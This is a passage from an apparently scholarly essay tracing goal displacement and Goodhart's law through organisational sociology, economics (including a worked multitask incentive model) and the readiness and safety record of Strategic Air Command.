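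A self-reinforcing loop need not grow forever. Suppose ten new rules cause enough trouble that managers add five more, those five lead to two or three more, and so on, with each round half the size of the last. The total will level off at about twenty. If each round were as large as the one before, the number of rules would grow without limit. March and Simon's diagrams show the direction of each effect but not its size, so we cannot use them to predict which offices will eventually stop adding rules. They are better understood as a list of the links a researcher would have to measure.

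### When nobody can test success

March and Simon had their own explanation of how a department's aims come to replace those of the whole organization. It starts from bounded rationality, the idea that people make decisions with limited attention, information and capacity to calculate. Simon's hierarchy of means and ends lets officials work within these limits by giving each of them a more immediate goal. A fire captain, for example, can focus on putting out fires without having to work out what makes a good city.

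March and Simon called a goal operational if people can tell, at least roughly, which of two actions serves it better. "Reduce deaths from fire" is operational, but "promote the general welfare" is not, since no one can say whether a new fire engine promotes it more than a new library. When people can't test their actions against the larger goal, they judge their work by the nearest goal they can test against, which is usually that of their own unit. Departments that share an operational goal can settle a dispute by working out which action serves it better, while departments that don't share one have to bargain.

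Simon had met the problem twenty years earlier. In a 1938 book on city services, he and Clarence Ridley, who ran the city managers' association, reviewed ways of measuring the work of police, libraries, parks and other departments. According to *Holding Accountability to Account*, they concluded that numerical measures were mostly unsuitable, because the services had several purposes that were hard to define and nobody could say how much weight each deserved. A difference between two cities might also come from local conditions rather than the staff's skill or effort.

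People who start working toward a unit's goal keep doing so for several reasons. They notice what bears on the goal and overlook the rest. They talk mostly to colleagues who share it, and the reports they receive have already passed through people with the same concerns. In 1958, DeWitt Dearborn and Simon tested whether executives notice what bears on their own unit's goal. They gave 23 executives from one company a long description of a steel firm and asked each to take the view of someone taking over the whole firm and name its most important problem. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17.

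The executives had nothing to gain from their answers, and the researchers had told them to look beyond their own departments, so their answers are good evidence for attention substitution and would be hard to explain as gaming. Still, the sample was tiny, and people may name the problem they know best because they can judge it best. The experiment also did not try to show that the sales executives had come to value sales above the firm's success.

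### One measure, several, or a weighted score

Ridgway's 1956 paper explains why supplying a test for a goal that lacks a usable one often fails, and it covers more than problems with single counts. In one factory, according to Martin, a production quota led managers to pick out the easy orders toward the end of the month, regardless of which had been placed first. Ridgway also criticized standard costing, an accounting method that compares actual costs with planned ones. Managers spent a great deal of time arguing over how to divide shared expenses and explaining away the differences, which added nothing to the factory's output.

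Many writers had recommended using several measures together. The management writer Peter Drucker, for example, wanted firms to watch eight areas, including innovation, profitability, and workers' attitudes. This makes it harder to look good by doing one thing, but the list does not help a manager judge whether an hour of training is worth the lost output. The pressure to improve one figure may also ease when the manager can point to another. The employment agency's eight counts had a related weakness, since two of them could improve at a client's expense without showing that anyone was withholding openings.

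A composite measure avoids some of these problems by giving each item a weight and adding them up. The manager no longer has to guess which item matters most, but the weights may be wrong. Suppose an employment office awards ten points for a placement and one for an interview. If a difficult placement takes ten hours and an interview takes half an hour, the placement earns one point an hour and the interview earns two. An interviewer who wants a high score will hold interviews, even though the office values a placement ten times as much. To prevent this, the managers would have to set weights that account for the time and difficulty of each case, which vary from client to client.

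Ridgway's evidence on composites was mixed. He found no reported harm from the American Institute of Management's system for ranking companies, but outsiders ran it, and the managers it ranked did not work under it. Martin's summary of a US Air Force composite, however, lists tension, lower morale, hostility between crews and distorted communication among its effects. Distorted communication is the most serious of these for anyone relying on the score, since it suggests that commanders were getting worse information from a system meant to inform them.

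Ridgway called measures useful tools and objected to their careless use. His cases describe what went wrong after managers introduced a measure but rarely how well the work had gone before, so they don't show that organizations do better without measures. He was surely right that managers knew too little about how measurement affects behavior, and he asked for research on it.

### Intangible goals

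By the late 1960s, scholars had described goal displacement in many settings, and some began asking where it was most likely. Warner and Havens (1968), in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*, linked it to goals that are hard to specify or observe. Church leaders who want to deepen their members' faith cannot see whether they are succeeding, but they can see attendance, donations and the condition of the building. They will tend to spend their time on these, and may come to treat high attendance as proof of faith.

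This is close to March and Simon's point about goals without a usable test, applied to whole organizations instead of departments. Researchers could test it by comparing a polio charity with a charity for moral improvement. If intangibility matters, the polio charity should keep to its purpose better, because it can count polio cases and will know when they have nearly disappeared. Organizations with tangible goals should also find it easier to notice when they have drifted from them.

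The employment agency is evidence against any strong version of this idea. A job placement is about as tangible as a public goal can be, and the agency later counted placements without much trouble. Interviews still displaced placements as the goal because managers had chosen to count interviews. When managers switched to counting placements, interviewers fought over the credit. Intangible goals may make displacement more likely, but it can also happen when the goal is easy to measure.

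An organization's age may also matter. William Starbuck, whom Perrow cites in Blau and colleagues, thought that members of young organizations tend to be committed to the goals, but later get more of their satisfaction from their colleagues' company and so worry less when the goals change. Anyone comparing a new charity with an old church would have to account for age before attributing goal displacement to intangible goals.

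### Does an organization have a goal to displace?

All of these theories assume that an organization has a goal. Richard Cyert and James March disagreed, writing in 1963 that only individuals have goals. They described a firm as a coalition of groups with different interests. Sales staff, for example, want variety, while production staff want long, uniform runs. Different goals get attention at different times, so the firm never has to make them consistent. In good years, spare resources, which Cyert and March called organizational slack, also let more groups get what they want. On this view, what looks like goal displacement may be the result of one group prevailing over others.

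A related complaint, which critics had also made against Selznick, was reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) describes critics who attacked theories in which a system has "needs" and mechanisms arise to serve them. These critics wanted explanations based on what people thought they were doing. March and Simon are open to this objection where their loops include a demand for control without specifying who makes it, although it is usually easy to identify a manager who does.

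In 1964 Simon offered one defense of the idea that organizations have goals. People can act on aims that are not their own, because they accept a job's requirements when they take it. An interviewer in an employment office may work only for the salary but still spend the morning matching clients to vacancies. The goal of placing people in jobs then influences what happens in the office, even if it is nobody's personal ambition. This defense works well for clear duties, but less well for the purposes of a whole agency, which may not appear in anyone's job description.

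Perrow had given a more useful reply in his 1961 article on goals in complex organizations. He complained, in a passage that Quotewise reproduces, that most studies took official statements of goals "at face value". Official goals are too vague to settle the many choices involved in running an organization. A hospital whose charter commits it to good care may still have to choose between buying research equipment and opening another ward for poor patients. A researcher finds an organization's operative goals by looking at how it makes such choices.

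He also tried to explain who sets the operative goals. Every organization has to raise money, gain public acceptance, find skilled people and coordinate their work. The group that can perform whichever task is hardest at the time gains power and shapes the goals. This would explain why trustees, doctors and administrators controlled his hospital in turn, as its hardest task shifted from raising donations to providing technical treatment and then to coordinating specialists.

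An operative goal is a pattern in an organization's decisions, which anyone can check against budgets, appointments and admissions. Saying that an agency has displaced its goal then means that it used to favor one of two conflicting aims and now favors the other. Selznick's evidence about the Tennessee Valley Authority's shoreline has this form. It doesn't assume a group mind, so someone who thinks only individuals have goals could accept it.

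The reply is weaker when researchers can observe only behavior. If an organization's operative goal is whatever its decisions favor, it cannot fail to pursue that goal, and incompetence becomes impossible to recognize. A hospital that turned away poor patients by mistake would be counted as having that as a goal. Perrow tied operative goals to policies partly for this reason, but a policy can have results that nobody chose. No manager at the employment agency had a policy of withholding jobs from applicants, and it is unclear whether the hoarding was an operative goal or a failure.

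Researchers also cannot tell from budgets and admissions whether a hospital's administrators are cynical, sincere or too busy to notice which patients have stopped coming. Perrow grew less confident about goals. In his 1968 article in Blau and colleagues, he wrote that a serious student of the subject finds "no certainty about what should be labeled a goal", or about where goals come from and what effect they have. He still thought that a theory of organizations would fail if it left out the question of what ends people's behavior served.

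## Goodhart's law and the economics of rewarded measures, 1975 to 2000

Central banks in the 1970s wanted to slow inflation, which was a clearer goal than Perrow's hospital had. But inflation responds slowly to central bank policy, so several banks used the money supply, the total of cash and bank deposits in the economy, as a guide. This total has several versions, depending on which deposits are counted, and some of them had risen and fallen with spending in the past. The banks chose a version and set a target for its growth, but its relationship with spending then broke down.

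Charles Goodhart, a British economist at the Bank of England, later described this in an account reproduced in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018). He would have expected the relationships to weaken somewhat after an oil shock, a burst of inflation, and a boom and bust in property, but they seemed to break down worst for the totals that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he said as a humorous aside that this followed "Goodhart's Law", that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. Readers who want the original wording now usually consult a reprint of his conference paper, Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984).

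If a central bank restrains the deposits that count toward its target, banks and their customers have a reason to use deposits that do not count. Spending can then go on as before while the targeted total stops tracking it. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* describes an early check, a 1985 comparison of several developed economies by the economist Andersen. In each country, the total that policymakers targeted behaved differently from the other totals. An oil shock cannot easily explain the difference, because it would have affected all the totals. But central banks did not choose their targets at random, so targeting itself may not be the cause.

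These events can be explained without assuming that anyone mistook a means for an end. The depositors who moved their savings had never shared the central bank's goal, and the central bankers who set the targets could see that the targets had stopped working.

### Campbell's two laws

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He had presented an earlier version at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. Writing about how to evaluate social programs, he proposed two "pessimistic laws": the more people use a number to make decisions about society, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number, and the more likely it will be to distort whatever it was meant to monitor.

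Police work showed how rewarding a measure can corrupt both the number and the process it is meant to monitor. Some cities judged their police by the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the crime, which corrupted only the number. But the sociologist Jerome Skolnick also found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and he believed that many of these confessions were false. The clearance rate had therefore also changed the sentences that courts imposed.

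Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, and he drew it from many places, including Blau's employment agency. When Soviet planners judged a nail factory by the weight of its output, it made only the largest nails, and when they counted nails, it made only the smallest. In Texarkana, a school program paid private contractors based on how much each child's test scores improved, and the contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test. Their reply is weak evidence that they had come to see the score as the goal itself, because they were defending their fees.

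His last example was the "body count" in the Vietnam War. Early estimates of enemy casualties were impossible to check and too large to believe, so the US military began to count only the bodies left on the battlefield, to get a more cautious figure. Commanders then used the count to rate battalions, and having bodies to count became a goal alongside older ones such as holding territory. Because the enemy included people of both sexes and many ages, it was also easy to count a dead civilian as a dead fighter.

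Campbell went further and attributed Lieutenant William Calley's part in the massacre of villagers at My Lai to the need for bodies to put in the weekly report. He gave no evidence about Calley's motives, and a massacre can have many other causes. His general account is more convincing, but it mixes two explanations. Senior officers pressed field commanders to score well, which suggests that commanders gamed the count, while Campbell's phrase "the worship of a quantitative indicator" suggests that officers had come to value the count for itself.

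Campbell also looked for measures that had not been corrupted. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the election results, although the city guarded its ballots much more carefully. He thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. This suggests that the stakes matter more than the safeguards. He noted that an outside evaluator had discovered the cheating in Texarkana, and wanted such checks built into the design of programs.

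### When soldiers got to go home

Steven Kerr argued in the management article *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1975, updated as Kerr 1995) that people so often fail to do what their superiors hope for because their superiors reward something else. One insurance company measured the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Customers complained about underpayments but not overpayments, so new employees soon learned the motto "When in doubt, pay it out!"

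Kerr's best-known example compares American soldiers in the Second World War and Vietnam. He assumed that a high command mainly wants to win, while most frontline soldiers mainly want to get home alive. In the Second World War, soldiers went home when their side had won. Refusing to take a hill would prolong the war, so obedience served their own aim. In Vietnam, soldiers went home when their tour ended, whether or not the war was won. Refusing a dangerous order could help them survive until then, and Kerr wrote that mutineers were far more likely to be sent for rest than punished. He thought these rewards could help explain why disobedience was more common in Vietnam, without assuming that the soldiers were less patriotic.

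This argument is incomplete because one soldier's obedience could hardly change when the Second World War ended. A man who cared only about getting home would have let others do the fighting, so something else, such as loyalty to comrades or fear of punishment, must have kept soldiers obeying orders. The two wars also differed in how much support they had at home. Kerr admitted that he was oversimplifying, and he gave no figures to separate the effect of the fixed tour from these other factors.

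The soldiers were not an example of goal displacement either, because getting home alive was never a means to victory. Kerr applied the term to university grades instead. Grades exist to help students learn, but employers and graduate schools reward the grade itself, so students buy term papers and keep files of old examinations.

Kerr named four causes of such reward systems. Managers are fascinated by "objective" criteria, and they reward what they can easily see, such as a basketball player's points rather than his passes. Sometimes they put fairness ahead of results. Kerr thought the fixed tour in Vietnam might be an example, since it spread the danger among more people. The fourth cause was hypocrisy, where those who set the rewards are getting what they want despite stating a different goal. A researcher who overlooks this may report that the stated goal was displaced when those people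 never held it.

### Merton on citation counts

Merton had by then returned to the sociology of science, where he applied his idea of goal displacement to a new indicator, citations. In June 1974, a month after Campbell's talk in Hungary, he led a conference at Stanford on measuring science. One participant was Eugene Garfield, whose company sold an index of which scientific papers cited which others. The historian Csiszar (2020) recounts in *Gaming Metrics Before the Game* that Merton told the meeting he wanted "to get on the record the problem of goal displacement". Merton expected some scientists to change how they cited once officials treated citations as a measure of a scientist's contribution.

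Merton repeated the warning in a letter to Garfield. When an organization uses an indicator to hand out rewards, he wrote, people tend to manipulate it until it "no longer indicates what it once did". This is very close to Goodhart's law, and he wrote it a year before Goodhart's remark in Sydney. Merton was now using "goal displacement", the term he had inspired, to describe gaming. The officials in his 1940 essay sincerely came to care about the rules and seldom realized what had gone wrong, whereas a scientist who arranges with friends to cite one another's papers knows that the papers are no better for it.

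He also kept the older meaning. In 1969, he had complained of an emphasis on "publication for its own sake", almost regardless of what the publication contained, and scientists could easily value publication in this way without intending to deceive. The two meanings have coexisted ever since, so a claim that an indicator has caused goal displacement may refer to dishonesty or to sincere devotion to the indicator.

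Garfield took the warning calmly and said people would have to stop using citations to judge quality if the problem became serious. Merton reassured him that science would change only if universities and funders used citation counts on a massive scale for appointments, promotions and grants, which he thought was "not in the cards". He was wrong, and the use of citation counts spread widely in the following decades. Around 1981, when Garfield's company planned a product for evaluating individual researchers, Merton told him he was helping to build a practice whose misuse he could not control.

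### How the law got its modern wording

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), in which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote about the growing inspection of British universities. She took the idea from a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin, who wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern's example was the upper-second-class degree, the second-highest grade a British student can get. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about any particular student.

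Strathern's wording covers much more than Goodhart's remark did. Goodhart said that a relationship in past data would tend to collapse when policymakers tried to exploit it. In Strathern's version, any measure stops being good once it becomes a target, which is too strong. Blau's interviewers fought over the credit for placements, but an office that counted placements still had a better idea of how many people it had found work for than one that counted interviews.

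Csiszar points out that Hoskin had meant to criticize this way of thinking. If people believe that a measure causes trouble only when it becomes a target, they will look for better targets and take measurement itself for granted. Csiszar also sees a difference in emphasis between Goodhart's law and Merton's idea. People who cite the law usually worry that the number has become unreliable, while sociologists who wrote about goal displacement worried about how the work had changed. In a university, the first group would ask whether citation counts still identify good scientists, and the second would ask how the counts affect which research projects scientists choose.

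### Four ways an indicator can fail

Two decades later, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), researchers interested in artificial intelligence, tried to make the law more exact. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* describes four ways the link between an indicator and a goal can break when somebody pushes the indicator up: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Invented examples from military readiness can illustrate all four.

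The regressional variant comes from chance. Suppose a command ranks its squadrons by one inspection to find the readiest. Each score is the squadron's true readiness plus some luck, such as good weather on the day, so the top squadron is probably both good and lucky. If the average score is 70, luck accounts for half the variation in scores, and both luck and readiness follow a bell curve, then a squadron that scores 90 has an expected true readiness of 80. Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid this effect. Garrabrant and Abram Demski write in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that it seems the easiest variant to beat, because one can work out the expected luck and subtract it. Both points are right, since the command can correct its estimate but cannot find out which squadron was lucky.

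The size of the effect depends on how large the errors can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang found only a weak effect for errors that follow a bell curve. In that case, the command's best choice is still the squadron with the highest score. But if very large errors are more common than very large differences in readiness, the relationship can reverse, so that among the top-scoring squadrons, a higher score goes with lower readiness.

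In the extremal variant, the indicator tracks the goal within the usual range but not beyond it. Pilots who fly fifteen hours a month are likely to be sharper than pilots who fly five. A command that knows this might order its crews to fly sixty, and end up with tired pilots and worn-out aircraft. The earlier figures could not have shown this danger, because nobody had observed crews flying that much. This variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the indicator can suddenly stop tracking the goal.

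The causal variant arises when somebody changes the indicator without changing what made it informative. Suppose squadrons with full stores of spare parts are usually ready, because careful maintenance crews keep their shelves stocked. Headquarters notices the pattern and ships parts to every base. The careless crews now have full shelves too but are still careless, so a full shelf no longer indicates a ready squadron. Headquarters may have acted in good faith, and the parts may even help.

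In the adversarial variant, the people being measured have aims of their own. A squadron commander who wants a promotion might move working parts from aircraft the inspectors will not see to aircraft they will see. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this variant with Campbell's law and the story of the "cobra effect", in which British officials in India supposedly offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

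Of the four variants, only the adversarial one requires someone to outwit the people who rely on the indicator, and it includes most of what earlier writers called gaming. The regressional variant isn't goal displacement, because a command can overrate a lucky squadron while everyone keeps the right goal in mind. The other two become goal displacement if headquarters finds that full shelves no longer mean ready squadrons but keeps filling them anyway, because the means has then replaced the goal. If headquarters stops counting full shelves, it has only corrected a mistake.

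### Paying for one task out of two

Economists had meanwhile worked out how a reward for one task can damage another, even when the measure is accurate and nobody cheats. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) began with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought such pay would make teachers work harder. Opponents thought teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and clear writing to drill the basic skills that appear on tests. Earlier models could not represent this dispute because they gave each worker only one task.

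In a small version of their model, an officer divides effort between readiness, *a*, and safety, *s*. The command can measure readiness and rewards it at a rate of *w* per unit. It cannot measure safety, but each unit is worth *b* to the officer. The burden of this effort on the officer is (*a*² + *s*²)/2 + *g*·*a*·*s*. The squares mean that each further hour of a task is more tiring than the last. The number *g* is the degree to which work on one task makes the other harder, for example because both draw on the same working day.

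The officer chooses *a* and *s* to make *wa* + *bs* minus this cost as large as possible. At the best choice, a little more of either task brings in exactly as much as it costs:

*w* = *a* + *gs*

*b* = *s* + *ga*

Solving the two equations together gives

*a* = (*w* − *gb*)/(1 − *g*²)

*s* = (*b* − *gw*)/(1 − *g*²)

as long as neither comes out below zero. In the second formula, *w* has a minus sign in front of it, so when *g* is positive, a higher reward for readiness reduces the work on safety. The following figures are an illustration with *g* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.6, and do not come from any real force.

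| Reward for readiness (*w*) | Readiness effort (*a*) | Safety effort (*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 |

When the reward doubles, the officer does three times as much work on readiness and stops working on safety. The officer cares about safety as much in the last row as in the first, and reports readiness truthfully throughout.

The result depends on the tasks competing. If *g* were zero, the officer would put 0.6 into safety whatever the reward for readiness. If *g* were negative, so that work on one task made the other easier, a higher reward would improve both. This might happen with a checklist that catches both faulty and unsafe parts. The reward also does harm only because the officer was willing to work on safety without being paid for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that teachers would teach some higher-level thinking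 without a bonus.

If the command can measure readiness perfectly, the best reward rate under their formula is the value of a unit of readiness minus *g* times the value of a unit of safety. If each unit is worth 1 to the command and *g* is 0.5, the command should pay 0.5 per unit of readiness. It should pay less for the measured task when the unmeasured one is more important.

In an extreme case, an employer should pay no bonus for a task it can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a builder remodeling a house, where the owner can check whether the work finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes. They assume that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how to divide it, because an hour spent on speed is exactly as tiring as an hour spent on care. Any bonus for speed would then draw all of the effort into speed. If a job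 done without care is worthless, the owner does best to pay a fixed fee, even though finishing on time is valuable and easy to measure.

They also suggest grouping the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another with weaker incentives. A base could make one officer responsible for readiness and pay another a flat salary to look after safety. This works only if the tasks can be separated. If the readiness officer's crews load the weapons, they also decide how safely to load them.

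Holmstrom and Milgrom support their model with two business patterns that it predicts. Electronic component makers tended to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent agents on commission, when it was hard to measure what each person sold. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90 percent of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Both patterns concern how companies chose to pay people. Nobody in these studies observed a worker shifting effort away from an unmeasured task because of a bonus.

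### Cheating in schools

Researchers could observe the problem more directly in schools, because tests leave records. Bohte and Meier (2000), in *Goal displacement*, applied the sociologists' term to Texas schools. They noted that governments often judge agencies by outputs, such as inspections, rather than by social outcomes, such as less workplace discrimination. Test results are also outputs, and a school can improve them by teaching better or by keeping weak students from taking the test.

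Bohte and Meier called the dishonest response "organizational cheating", which emphasizes the agency rather than individual employees. *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards*, a later study of elementary schools in Georgia, supports this emphasis. It combined administrative records and surveys with documents from the cheating scandals, and found that focusing on individual teachers did not adequately explain the cheating, especially the large outbreaks, which tended to arise when the decision to break the rules moved to more senior levels of the school system.

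That finding complicates the question of motive. Officials who order cheating to raise a district's scores are gaming the measure, but a teacher who changes answers on a principal's instructions may be acting from fear, like Blau's anxious agents, and may gain nothing from the higher score except being left alone.

### Incentives and values

Unlike Merton's account, Holmstrom and Milgrom's does not require people to change what they value. In the illustration above, the officer's concern for safety stays at 0.6 while safety work falls to nothing. So a drop in safety work after a command begins to reward readiness is not evidence that anyone has stopped caring about safety. Of the three explanations, gaming is closest to the officer's behavior, but the officer tricks no one, because the readiness is real. The behavior becomes gaming if the officer knows that the mission as a whole is worse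 off.

Goal displacement can occur without a measure, and Goodhart's law does not apply to those cases. The officials who rejected Balchen's citizenship application had no quota to meet, and the Tennessee Valley Authority did not give up its shoreline policy to improve an indicator.

As in the employment office, withdrawing the reward would help to tell the explanations apart, and the difference can be calculated from the model. Suppose the command raises the reward for readiness from 0.6 to 1.0, safety work falls from 0.40 to 0.13, and the command then lowers the reward to 0.6 again. An officer who was only responding to the reward will go back to 0.40. But an officer who has meanwhile come to value readiness for its own sake, at 0.4 per unit, will stay at 0.13, because readiness is still worth 1.0 per unit to that officer in total.

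Under attention substitution, an officer might care about safety at *b* = 0.6 but be so busy with readiness reports that only half of this concern comes to mind when planning the day. The officer then behaves as if *b* were 0.3, and at a reward of 0.6 does no safety work. A reminder about accidents that brought the full concern to mind would return safety work to 0.40.

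## Alert readiness and safety at Strategic Air Command, 1948 to 1990

Strategic Air Command (SAC) ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers from 1946 until 1992, and its land-based nuclear missiles from the late 1950s. Its crews trained for a nuclear war that never came, so their commanders could judge them only by their performance in training. The commanders scored almost everything and used the scores to decide whom to promote and whom to remove. If rewarding measured readiness can draw effort away from unmeasured safety, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, SAC is a likely place to find that effect.

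### Bomb scores and the Dayton exercise

When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in October 1948, he received a briefing on its "bomb scores", which recorded how far crews missed their targets in practice. He found them too good to believe. According to Deaile (2015) in *The SAC Mentality*, crews had earned those scores on practice runs at 12,000 to 15,000 feet, far below the height they would fly in a war, because their radar worked badly higher up. They aimed at large radar reflectors in the middle of the ocean, which were easy to find.

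In January 1949, LeMay sent the whole command on a simulated attack from 30,000 feet against an airfield at Dayton, Ohio. No aircraft completed the mission as planned. Some broke down on the way up, and some crews could not cope with the altitude.

The earlier scores look like the result of gaming, since somebody had chosen the easy targets. But LeMay recalled that "everybody thought they were doing fine" (quoted in *SAC's Half Century*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013). If he was right, the crews and their commanders had lost sight of what the scores were supposed to predict, which is closer to attention substitution. However, LeMay had a reason to make the command he inherited look bad.

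His remedy was to make practice more like war. Crews flew longer missions at higher altitudes, against American cities that resembled their Soviet targets. Deaile reports that the average miss fell from 3,679 feet at the start of 1949 to 2,928 feet for medium bombers and 2,268 feet for heavy ones by the end of the year. He also repeats a claim that scores had improved by 500 percent by 1950, which is hard to reconcile with these distances. Still, the crews were bombing more accurately under harder conditions, so LeMay could learn more about the command's readiness from the new scores than from the old ones.

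### Inspections, ratings and promotions

An inspection team could land at a SAC base without notice and order the wing commander to carry out his war plan while the team watched. A commander whose wing failed could lose his post. Other evaluators arrived unannounced to fly with individual crews. One navigator told Melvin Deaile that somebody seemed to be evaluating every other flight, and that a missing checklist page could mean failure.

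The command also rated each unit on a points system that covered supply, personnel, operations and much else. LeMay changed the weights as needed. If supply was poor, he raised the points for supply, and "automatically people work on that", he recalled. A commander who did not fix a low score was replaced. Ridgway had criticized composite scores whose fixed weights might be wrong. LeMay's adjustments partly addressed this problem, but he could adjust the weights only for things the system already counted.

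Units counted many things. Deaile's doctoral dissertation, *The SAC Mentality* (2007), mentions venereal disease rates, officers' club membership and donations to the command's aid fund. Every night, bases reported how many aircraft and crews were ready for war, and LeMay looked over the figures by eight the next morning.

On-time takeoffs mattered a great deal. James Wells, a mechanic in Texas, remembered a pilot who tapped a sticking altimeter so hard that he broke the glass. Wells sat in the pilot's lap and replaced the instrument as the ten-engine bomber taxied to the runway, then left the plane before it took off on schedule. Nobody was hurt, but a half-hour delay in peacetime would have harmed nothing except the score.

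Some airmen cheated outright, at least on minor tests. After a flight, a crew might have to spend several days in the wild with only the gear they carried. At one base everybody learned where this exercise took place, and an airman's wife arrived by boat with supplies. The base then started choosing the sites at random.

The best-known reward was the "spot promotion", a temporary higher rank with higher pay, which LeMay first obtained for his crews in 1949. Wing commanders ranked their crews every quarter by bomb scores, tests and in-flight evaluations, and the top 15 percent were eligible. A whole crew lost the promotion if one member failed a test or even broke a leg. Forty-three officers and 63 enlisted men lost theirs in 1951. The command could award 437 of these promotions to officers in fiscal year 1953 and 766 two years later. The number peaked at more than 900 in 1959, and the Air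 Force ended the program in 1965.

Spot promotions were a strong incentive. Crews lost them while converting to a new type of bomber, because they could not carry out the war plan until they finished. Horace Wade, who had six months to convert his wing, said it took only five because the crews wanted their rank back. In 1950, crews on nuclear duty at home could get spot promotions, but crews bombing North Korea at first could not, because their units did not count as "combat ready". This made sense if the command existed to deter the Soviet Union, but it must have seemed strange to the crews bombing North Korea.

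The evidence about this system is uneven. Deaile's promotion figures come from a study by the command's own history office. He and the magazine rely mostly on LeMay's later statements for the weighted ratings, and LeMay did not give the weights. Much of the detail about daily life comes from veterans whom Deaile met at reunions in 2006, half a century afterwards. Veterans who attend reunions are probably prouder of their old command than those who stay away.

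### What the scores could say about safety

SAC's commanders did measure flying safety. In 1948 the command had about 65 major aircraft accidents per 100,000 hours flown. LeMay blamed crews who skipped their checklists, and he made the commander of any wing that had an accident fly to headquarters and explain it to him in person. Within two years SAC had the lowest accident rate in the Air Force.

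Aircraft crashed often enough for LeMay to compare the safety of wings by their crash records. There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, so he could not use that measure to distinguish careful wings from lucky ones. A commander who took more risks with his weapons to launch them faster would see his readiness score rise and, unless he was very unlucky, no other change.

Harsh penalties also gave people a reason to hide mistakes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a saying in the command was "To err is human; to forgive is not SAC policy". In 1958, a bomber dropped an atomic bomb near Florence, South Carolina. There was no nuclear explosion, but the bomb's conventional explosives destroyed a house and injured the family who lived there. Newspapers reported that the lock holding the bomb had malfunctioned, but veterans told Deaile that an officer had grabbed the emergency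 release by accident. If they remembered correctly, the public explanation left out a crew member's mistake.

### Counting weapons on alert

The United States would have about thirty minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack. To avoid losing its bombers on the ground, SAC began keeping crews on round-the-clock alert in October 1957, with loaded aircraft that could take off within fifteen minutes. By 1960 a third of its bombers and tankers were on alert. From 1961 it also kept up to twelve armed bombers in the air at all times.

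The number of weapons on alert is a better indicator of readiness than the old bomb scores. A loaded bomber with its crew beside it is readier than one in a hangar, so the count can rise without anyone cheating. But each additional armed weapon is also one more that could be in a crash or a fire, and the count does not measure that risk.

The number of bombers and missiles on alert rose fastest in October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to Deaile's dissertation, SAC increased its bombers on alert from 652 to 912, its missiles on alert from 122 to 182, and its bombers on airborne alert from 12 to 66. Deaile writes that the crisis ended "without a serious incident".

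Scott Sagan's chapter in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* describes a different kind of case. SAC put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, then launched the tenth over the Pacific because a test was scheduled. Sagan says that nobody responsible considered how Soviet intelligence might interpret a launch from a base that had just armed its missiles. No one had anything to gain from keeping to the test schedule that week, so the people involved seem to have been following a routine while their attention was elsewhere.

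### Malmstrom, October 1962

Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where the Air Force uncovered widespread cheating on missile officers' tests in 2014, received some of the first Minuteman missiles. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, officers there improvised changes to the controls so that they could launch the missiles immediately and without permission, which seriously violated the safety rules. The Air Force investigated after the crisis, but someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from learning that the officers had been able to do this.

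Sagan's account of the incident is only a few sentences long. The officers who made the changes knew about them, and so did whoever altered the evidence. Sagan does not say who altered it or how far up the chain of command the knowledge went. He does say that the commands involved in this and other incidents of the crisis did not change their procedures.

SAC was counting its missiles on alert at the time and quickly adding more. But Sagan mentions no promotion, rating or praise that the officers received for getting their missiles ready. They certainly gained the ability to fire at once if war broke out.

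The officers may have wanted a faster launch for military reasons. In late October 1962 a war seemed possible within hours, and a missile that could not be launched in time would deter nobody. On this reading, they broke a rule to serve the purpose of the force as they understood it. But the force was also meant never to launch without the president's order, and they gave that up for a faster launch. Alternatively, they may have been under pressure to report the missiles as ready, and made the changes so that the reported number would be true.

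The altered evidence shows that someone knew the changes were against the rules and feared the consequences. This does not settle the matter, because a person can hide a broken rule while believing that breaking it was right, and people in a command that did not forgive errors had strong reason to hide one. It would help to know when the wing first reported these missiles as ready and whether headquarters had been asking for them.

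### The bomber over Thule

The United States built a large radar station at Thule, in northwest Greenland, to detect Soviet missiles on their way to North America. SAC planned to launch its bombers if the radar gave warning. But if the link to Thule went dead, SAC would not know whether the cause was a broken cable or a Soviet bomb. The air defense command, NORAD, installed sensors at the base that would signal a nuclear explosion. SAC also had a B-52 bomber circle above the base so that its crew could tell headquarters whether the base was still there.

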